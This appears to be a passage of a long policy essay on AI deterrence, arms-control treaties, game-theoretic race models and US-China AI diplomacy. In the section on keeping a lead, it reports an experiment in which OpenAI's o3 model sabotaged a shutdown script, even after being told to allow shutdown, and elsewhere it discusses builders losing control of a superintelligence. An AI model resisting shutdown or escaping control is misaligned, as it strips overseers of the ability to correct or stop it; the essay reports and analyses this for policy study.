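Abecassis replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. Automation also increases gradually, so there is no clear day on which a state crosses the line. Moving the line earlier is difficult too, because a company that trains a model to program better probably also makes it better at AI research, even if it did not intend to. Engineers can then keep improving the model after training in ways that even they cannot fully foresee, let alone a foreign spy agency.

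In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics. They argue that most projections give rivals months or years to respond, and that states could add earlier red lines as they learned more about each other's projects. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

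The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone notices a national blackout at once, but a company's shift to automated research happens inside its own offices, and outsiders would have to judge from limited evidence whether it had gone too far.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on how hard it is to see a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much and are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they were already watching Chinese AI closely. Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack, or might miss a new technique and respond too late. A government more afraid of responding too late might attack on weak evidence, and its rival,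 expecting this, would have a reason to strike first. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They think MAIM's transparency measures would reduce it. Abecassis finds this circular because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. They could avoid this by threatening something unrelated to AI until the rival opened its laboratories, but the rival would regard that as blackmail.

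*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a MAIM regime would also need the main projects to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, yet vulnerable enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Better security at laboratories, which nearly everyone wants, might therefore weaken the deterrent.

### Reaching the project and daring to attack it

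A sabotaged project can often recover. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have affected. In two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other. Abecassis has not seen a game in which sabotage stopped either side, though he admits the sample is small.

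If a state whose project is sabotaged loses only the project, sabotage has to be almost certain to succeed for the threat to deter it. As with deterring treaty cheats, the chance that sabotage stops the project for good must exceed *G* / (*G* + *S*), where *G* is the value of the prize and *S* is now the money the state has put in. If the prize is worth a hundred times the investment, rivals need about a 99% chance of success. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, similarly argued that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is attacked.

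Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced regardless. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think current projects are vulnerable. Frontier training uses hardware worth billions of dollars in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Blocking chips seems the most promising of these measures, since a developer cannot replace missing chips by restoring a backup.

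The attacker also has to be willing to carry out the sabotage, and Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that fear of retaliation could deter the attacker. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if the American government expected this, it would not take their threat of sabotage seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a saboteur may never be identified. That answer works for covert sabotage but not for a missile strike on an American data centre, because the United States would know who launched it.

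More recent work has not settled whether a nuclear power would take the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", and add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state would be especially likely to take that risk if its rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion, though by then, if Abecassis is right, it might be too late.

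*Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, argues that MAIM would work only if key leaders already believed in it. Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will change to support it, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. President Trump has since proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. MAIM requires leaders to believe this and also that a rival would fight to prevent such a win.

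Even MAIM's supporters do not expect it to last indefinitely. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a more stable and verifiable arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* expects better chips and algorithms to erode it. One defender of MAIM replied to Wildeford and Delaney that countries could keep their computing power centralised so that it remains vulnerable to sabotage. They would have to agree to do so.

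### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

The second position is to maintain a lead rather than aim for a stalemate. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make this case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it would gain from an agreement it did not keep. In their view, American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. They add that China is behind in frontier models and the chips that run them, so a general slowdown would help it catch up.

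They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They add the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, which shared civilian nuclear technology and sometimes ended up helping countries build weapons. They also think that inspectors could never verify an AI treaty, since the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this case, which the authors edited.)

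The treaties that MIRI and others propose rely on foreign inspectors, not on Chinese courts. It would be reasonable to expect China to cheat if each side policed itself, but with foreign inspectors the argument depends on whether they would see enough. The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign shows only that inspectors cannot tell good uses of a model from bad ones, and a limit on training compute applies whatever the model is used for.

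Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings." Yet they propose denying China computing power, including cloud access and chips already in circulation, which also requires tracking chips. They report that smugglers allegedly misled Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted chips were going, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Leaks like these are a problem for export controls as well as for a treaty, and if governments can close them, one of the strongest objections to a treaty is weaker.

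Dodge and Hochberg write that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to respond, so a credible penalty might have helped where better inspectors would not.

Critics of a treaty are right that it could bind the two sides unequally. A democracy finds it harder to hide a programme from its own press and courts, and if China evaded a slowdown for even a year, it could wipe out a lead of six or eight months. Their criticism would be fair if the treaty relied on good faith.

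### The Lawfare case, and what has changed

McBride and Thierer (2025) made an earlier version of this argument in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the legal site Lawfare on 29 January 2025. They claimed that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They argued that nations cheat when their security is at stake, so the United States should talk to others about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They also doubted that countries could agree on what "safe" or "aligned" means, since people within a single country do not. Monitoring would require deep access to models, data and code, which they thought companies and governments were highly unlikely to grant.

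They mainly criticized broad agreements such as the Council of Europe's convention, and the objection to vague terms is strong against those. It matters much less for a treaty that sets a FLOP threshold.

McBride and Thierer called the United States the clear leader in AI, but two days before their article appeared, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day because of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost under $6 million to train. They also listed AI-driven cyberattacks among the alarming claims of people who wanted new agreements. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. In April 2026, it reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The espionage supports McBride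 and Thierer's distrust of Beijing, but both reports make the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks harder to dismiss as hype.

McBride and Thierer also thought that countries without liberal values were unlikely to join global agreements. China has since promoted its own organisation for AI governance, and Dodge and Hochberg think it strongly wants arms control. The two pairs recommend the same policy despite nearly opposite predictions about whether China would sign a treaty. The US government has also become less hostile to domestic restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its newest models in response to demands from the Commerce Department, though they returned on 1 July.

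### A lead wide enough to set terms

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go "as quickly as possible" and deny its adversaries the means to follow. A safety argument can support the same policy. A country that is far enough ahead can slow down at the dangerous stage without being overtaken, as Shulman argued in 2023, and can offer terms to rivals who no longer expect to win. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might protect such a lead by hardening its AI projects, hiding their progress and threatening massive retaliation for sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would keep open the chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

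The US lead in models is narrow, usually estimated at around six to eight months, but its advantage in hardware is larger. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they think strict controls on chips, cloud access, software and talent could make it ten. On this view, the United States would have to use its hardware advantage to build a much longer lead in models than it has managed so far.

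The best reply, which the MIRI team also makes, is that winning does not make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues accept that racing might bring familiar dangers, such as losing or provoking a war, but stress that humanity could also lose control of AI. Dodge and Hochberg themselves provide evidence for this, describing an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They write that such systems are developing "a mind of their own". If so, an American lead would mean that an American company faced a much stronger version of the problem first, with less time to solve it.

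An American dash to superintelligence could also create the rival it is meant to defeat, by giving China a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues do not think China appears set on racing yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) discusses an argument by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would prefer to stop if it could be confident that the other would. Dodge and Hochberg think the two countries' goals are too opposed for that confidence to be possible.

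Another objection is that no lead would be wide enough. The political scientist James Fearon makes it in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection that RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published in September 2025. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously, without having tested the plan. If this took a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working and no backup, the chance of all of them working would be about 37%. The defender could also add decoys or hide more weapons. Fearon concludes that even a large lead in AI would give limited coercive power over China or the United States.

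If he is right, rivals have less to gain from racing and less reason to sabotage each other. Rendall and colleagues are not reassured, because people may be no better at guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas are at guessing how humans could defeat them. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack a data centre because it wrongly fears losing its deterrent.

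### Is AI in a "dead zone" for arms control?

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the editors conclude that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make the fullest argument for this view. They argue that states can safely give inspectors access to a technology only if it is fairly isolated from the rest of their military and economy. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but AI is spread throughout civilian and military life, and its civilian and military forms look almost the same. To check that a state was not developing forbidden military AI, inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and deployment plans, which would expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, in which states would rather compete than be inspected.

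They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI rather than limit AI itself. Members could do this through, for example, separate hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from lucrative markets.

Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against a ban on military uses of AI. A ceiling on training would treat civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart. Inspectors would still have to visit places that hold secrets, but they might need to learn only how much computation took place there. The cartel would also not cover the main danger that restraint treaties address. An AI company could automate its own research and lose control of the result while following every rule about marking military systems.

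The contributors draw different lessons. Sarah Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem and calls for baseline standards and verification. Fearon suggests the leading countries could cooperate to keep AI from helping people make biological and chemical weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation, though he expects monitoring to be much harder. Mueller recommends that Washington and Beijing look for common interests in reducing risk, and warns the leading country against overselling what AGI will do for its military.

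### Where deterrence and treaties meet

Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and they think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to build inspection tools they would otherwise neglect. *Superintelligence Strategy* says more bluntly that states will break their treaties unless they face a threat of force.

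Many treaty drafters, like advocates of deterrence, accept the use of force. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and MIRI's later draft allows similar escalation against non-members. Abecassis would keep the threat but draw the red line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips and the concentration of chips in data centres. These are easier to monitor than automated research, but states would have to give up advanced AI development altogether, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would stop only the destabilising kind.

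Dodge and Hochberg have less in common with the other camps, but a treaty would rely on the chip controls they recommend, with China helping to apply them.

Deterrence theorists expect threats to come first and agreements to grow out of them, which has the advantage that no legislature has to ratify a threat. But treaty drafters want the rules first, so that a government knows what will get it attacked. The circle that Abecassis describes favours at least some early agreement, perhaps a short one on what each side may inspect and which activities it considers intolerable. For a state that stays outside, the practical difference is who decides that it has gone too far. Under MAIM any rival with the means can decide alone, and even MIRI's draft lets a party act first and answer to the other members afterwards.

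## Why a state would join or stay out

A government considering a treaty compares what it would get by joining with what it would get by staying out, and both depend on what other governments do. Game theorists study such choices with simple models, looking for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. The models can show what a government would have to believe to prefer joining. They can't predict what the United States or China will do, because the results depend on how great the modeller assumes the dangers and rewards to be.

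### The race without a treaty

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race that a treaty would replace. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk of disaster.

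Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leading team is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by dropping its own to just under 0.2. It would accept the resulting risk of disaster, about 80%, because defeat is worth nothing to it. The runner-up cannot go below zero, so the leader can guarantee its win by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which means running a 70% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity,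 up to a maximum of 1.

This calculation assumes that everyone knows everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
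|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams usually raises the risk, and reducing enmity between them lowers it. Ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, because a team that does not know whether a rival is close behind has less reason to take risks. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's strength than for each to know only its own.

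This result is a problem for treaty designers, because inspectors who count a rival's chips also learn how close the rival is to winning. But the result applies to teams that have made no promises to each other. Under a treaty, inspectors could report whether a state is complying without reporting its progress, as Shulman's restricted AI inspectors would.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. Their model does not explain why a team would keep such an agreement. It also caps enmity at 1, and at that level it treats a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory, which rules out the main reason a hostile government might have for stopping.

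### Restraint as a shared good

No court or police force can reliably make a sovereign state keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it given what the others will do if it leaves. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modelled environmental treaties this way and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

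Suppose ten identical states are considering restraint. Each state that restrains itself loses 10 but provides a gain of 3 to every state, including itself. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 30 − 10 = 20. A state that does so alone gets 3 − 10 = −7, so without a treaty no state restrains itself and each gets 0.

Some of the states could form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members. With three members, each would get 9 − 10 = −1 from restraint, so they would not restrain themselves either. With four, each member gets 12 − 10 = 2, while the six outsiders get 12 each without restraining themselves. This coalition is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would abandon restraint and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. A fifth state would get 15 − 10 = 5 by joining, less than the 12 it gets as a free rider.

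Full membership is not stable. If one of the ten states left, the other nine would still get 17 each from restraint, so they would continue restraining themselves and the leaver would get 27 instead of 20. The nine could threaten to give up restraint, but carrying out the threat would not be in their interest. With four members, the world gets a total of 80 out of a possible 200.

If restraint on AI worked like this, most governments would praise the treaty and leave the restraint to others. The United States and China might still restrain themselves, because each is large enough that its own restraint would make it safer, but smaller states with good laboratories would have strong reasons to stay out.

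### Charging outsiders for staying out

In the ten-state example, joining costs a state 10 and brings it a benefit of 3, however many others have joined. Penalizing outsiders by at least the difference, 7, makes full membership stable, because a state that left would get at most 27 − 7 = 20, which is what it gets by staying.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, for example $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His calculations suggest that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries as long as the target price was no higher than $50 a ton. Without penalties, he found, coalitions are either small or require little of their members. In his simple model, each coalition chooses how far to cut emissions, so a larger treaty demands more from every member and gives each a stronger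 reason to leave. Ten identical countries in that model would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, in which countries change their behavior on the problem itself, from external penalties in another area, such as trade. If a member of an AI treaty cheats, the internal penalty is that the other members start racing again, which hurts them as well as the cheater. The external penalties in the AI proposals include loss of access to markets, chips and cloud services. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme is close to Nordhaus's club.

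An AI club would need a stronger penalty for staying out than a climate club does. The penalty has to outweigh what a state gives up by joining, and a government that believes superintelligence would make it the dominant power thinks it is giving up far more than the cost of cleaner electricity. An ordinary tariff is unlikely to outweigh that. A chip embargo, unlike a tariff, can also make superintelligence harder to build.

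The penalty for staying out also depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's sanctions cost an outsider 1 in the ten-state example. Four members then cannot recruit a fifth, since it would get 12 − 4 = 8 by staying out and 5 by joining. Once eight states have joined, a ninth gets 17 by joining and 16 by staying out, and the tenth then follows. Membership could therefore stay at four or reach ten. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that sanctions on outsiders can make each country want to join if enough others do.

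A penalty for staying out works only if members are willing to impose it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Paying states to join is not an easy substitute. Barrett (2000) writes that payments by themselves have almost no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain when every threat has to be credible. He thinks the ozone treaty's payments to poorer countries mostly shifted the problem to getting rich countries to pay.

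### When one holdout removes the benefit

The free rider in the ten-state example does well because the other states' restraint protects it anyway. This may not be true of dangerous AI. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe for everyone, restraint helps only if every state capable of building the system restrains itself.

Now suppose each of the ten states gets a benefit of 30 if all ten restrain themselves, and none otherwise. A state still loses 10 by restraining itself. The table compares what a state gets in the two versions, holding the other states' behaviour fixed.

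| Other states that restrain themselves | Shared benefit: restrain / do not | All-or-nothing benefit: restrain / do not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 / 0 | −10 / 0 |
| 4 | 5 / 12 | −10 / 0 |
| 8 | 17 / 24 | −10 / 0 |
| 9 | 20 / 27 | 20 / 0 |

When the benefit is shared, a state always does better by not restraining itself. When the benefit is all-or-nothing, so that it exists only if every state restrains itself, a state does better by joining only if all the others do. All states joining and no states joining are then both stable outcomes. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. No state can free ride, because staying out destroys the benefit, and no penalty is necessary once every state expects the others to join.

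Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects the others to do. A state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that all the others will is above one in three, because 30 times that chance is then more than the 10 it gives up. If there are nine others and they decide independently, the state must be about 89% sure of each one. If there is only one other, being a little over 33% sure of it is enough. A treaty is therefore much easier to start while few states can build the dangerous system.

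Treaty drafters can remove much of the risk of joining early by delaying all obligations until every capable state has ratified. A government that ratifies first loses little if another refuses, but any capable state can hold up the treaty to win concessions. The delay does not protect members from a state that ratifies and then cheats.

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies mainly on the expectation that other countries will sign once they understand the risks better. It reserves sanctions for those that still hold out.

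AI probably lies somewhere between the two versions of the example. Partial restraint could buy time for safety research, which would benefit outsiders too, so some free riding would remain. A more serious problem is that a state that races alone gains nothing in the all-or-nothing version, while people who expect a race think the winner would gain a great deal.

### Is a race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons people give for racing to superintelligence also make racing alone a bad choice. A race makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and governments know this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that a race is extremely dangerous.

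One argument against racing, shared by advocates of deterrence by sabotage, is that a race would give rivals a reason to attack the leading state's project before it was finished. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. It could not hide the project because the data centres would be too large. Rivals might also hold off if they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. If rivals could steal the leader's research, its lead would not be secure, and if they could not, they would have more reason to attack.

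If the project survives all this, its AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm every other military and AI system, and methods for controlling it might not keep up. If the builder lost control, the system would be stronger than the builder's own armed forces. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same decisive advantage over their own country's courts and legislature as over foreign armies, so an American project meant to save liberal democracy from China could end it in the United States.

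For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman consider the race a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. To fit their argument, a state that races alone must get 2 and the state it leaves behind 0. Their printed table reverses these two payoffs, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. With the corrected payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. They conclude that verification does not have to be close to perfect, and that rational leaders who understood the danger might need little enforcement.

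The argument is strong against anyone who wants a race for security alone and accepts that rivals might attack. But its conclusion depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for the lone racer. If that payoff were 12, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, both racing although both would prefer mutual restraint. A government could reasonably put the payoff that high if it thought it could control its AI and that no rival would dare to bomb its data centres, as some critics of sabotage-based deterrence believe.

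Katzke and Futerman also describe a cautious state that would race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either dominate the United States or lose control of the system. If the United States cares only about survival, it builds, because the chance of disaster is 10% if it builds and 20% if it waits. An agreement could change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

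### How much danger is enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty "seems fanciful". He expects that governments worried enough about superintelligence to want a treaty will also see that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, and that breaking out of the treaty would be too easy. Hunter Ash, another critic, argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A state that kept its promise would have nothing to retaliate with if another state broke its own. He therefore thinks states could deter each other only if they put the chance of disaster well above 50%.

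*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes both and answers Ash with a short model. If nobody builds a superintelligence, both states get 0. A state that wins with a system it controls gets *W*, and its rival loses the same amount. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability *q*, both states suffer a loss of *D*. A state that races alone then expects

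(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

This is worse than the 0 it would get from a mutual pause whenever

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If the chance of losing control is high enough, the two states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does. Ash says the chance has to be above 50% if losing control is only as bad as winning is good. If losing control is nine times as bad, a chance above 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1% is enough.

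Fear of losing the race does not change this threshold, which compares a mutual pause with racing alone, because a state that races alone has no rival to lose to. But it does raise how much each state must trust the other to pause. If the danger is 20% and loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If losing the race were also three times as bad as winning is good, the state would have to be about 62% sure.

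A leader who sees a small danger and a large prize would race whatever the rival did. If the danger is 2% and disaster is again nine times as bad as winning is good, a lone racer expects 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80 of the value of winning. Reassurance about the rival would therefore not be enough to stop such a leader. The other states would have to impose a penalty worth at least four-fifths of victory, or make victory much less likely. As a commenter on the post pointed out, a leader who expects a successful superintelligence to cure ageing might personally value winning as highly as they fear disaster.

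### Formal work on slower and safer development

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, put the same choice in terms of speed. Two identical countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development that neglects safety. One of them will certainly develop AGI first. It gets *A*, the other gets the smaller amount *B*, and if either accelerated, both pay a cost *c*. When both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

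(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the left side is 24. Both countries accelerate if they put the cost below 24. Above 24, mutual caution becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too. Both speeds lead to AGI, so the model describes a treaty that requires safety measures, not one that halts development.

Besides changing the perceived danger, negotiators can share the benefits so that *B* comes closer to *A*, or reduce what a country gains by accelerating first so that *x* comes closer to 0.5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two rival blocs and similarly finds that the most stable agreement is the one that least improves the first defector's chance of winning. MIRI's requirement that a departing member surrender its large chip clusters is meant to limit what a country gains by leaving.

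In a second version, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, collecting ordinary returns from AI along the way. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, those returns count for more, and each country can punish a defector by accelerating in later rounds. Caution can then last, provided that mutual caution brings higher returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. This favours an early agreement, since the threat of future punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. Shulman favours waiting because political will for binding controls should be strongest near "crunch time". If both are right, governments will be most willing to sign an agreement when it is hardest to keep.

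The RAND model assumes that the two countries see the same benefits and dangers. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), added cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a race model and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and six colleagues examine what happens when one country is ahead. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys, and pausing carries none. They measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. One case to consider is that the winner takes everything and governments are fairly sure superintelligence is possible.

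If neither country is ahead, the formulas imply that both race when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 times, both pause whatever they expect the other to do.

If one country has enough of a lead to have an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, trust stops mattering. Both race below about 1.4, and both pause above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, because the leader has a lead to protect and the laggard has little to lose. A treaty would have to give the laggard a reason to pause, and agreement between the two countries about the danger might not be enough. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing easier. When Roussel's team doubles the uncertainty, the two thresholds for evenly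 matched countries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Even when both countries pause in this model, one of them eventually wins safely, so the "moratorium" in the paper's title is closer to careful development than to a permanent ban. The team expects that pausing would be harder to sustain with more players. It also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, American polls and new AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they fall well short of showing that any government rates the harm from losing control above the model's thresholds.

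### Agreements that get harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes the cost of monitoring in a model where two countries agree to pause AI development and either may secretly resume. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly resumes and succeeds, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Both must pay for monitoring in advance, so neither will join if monitoring costs it more than the 1.5 it gains when both cooperate instead of race.

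Monitoring does not have to be very good to deter a breakout. A 32% chance of catching a country in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying, because a country that is caught falls back to the racing payoff of 1.0. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Countries that feared an irrational rival would want much better monitoring, and might not be willing to pay for it.

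The agreement also weakens with time. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project started later would run faster, and one started after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The other side then has less time to respond and needs more intensive monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never sign.

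Rivals that are nearly equal have even less time. A follower still six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the main example's monitoring cost. Slower growth in computing power would help, which is a reason to cap chip production, as MIRI's draft allows. Gan also suggests requiring both countries to do the same safety research during the pause, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends the main example to 25.5 months.

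In Gan's model, the only thing enforcing the agreement is the threat to start racing again, which isn't credible if the race is dangerous enough. When Gan assumes an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, a country that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than race too, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating at first. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and in this version the agreement holds from then until month 10.4. The nine states in the earlier example have the same problem, because they gain too much from restraint to abandon it when one state leaves. A chip embargo or a tariff avoids this problem, since a country can impose either without racing. But even when countries benefit from cooperating in Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two governments that expect each other to race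 will race.

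## What the United States and China have said and signed

In the game theorists' models, a government's choice between racing and restraint depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is and whether it expects its rival to stop. American and Chinese leaders' statements and agreements in the autumn of 2026 are evidence on both points. By early December they had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not accepted any binding limit on AI development.

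The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because the president thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. American documents about "super intelligence" therefore deal with AI in general, not just the far more capable systems that MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent.

### The Washington summit and the alert channel

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). That week his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*,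 reads this as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy does not fully match its public position. China's commerce ministry called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency.

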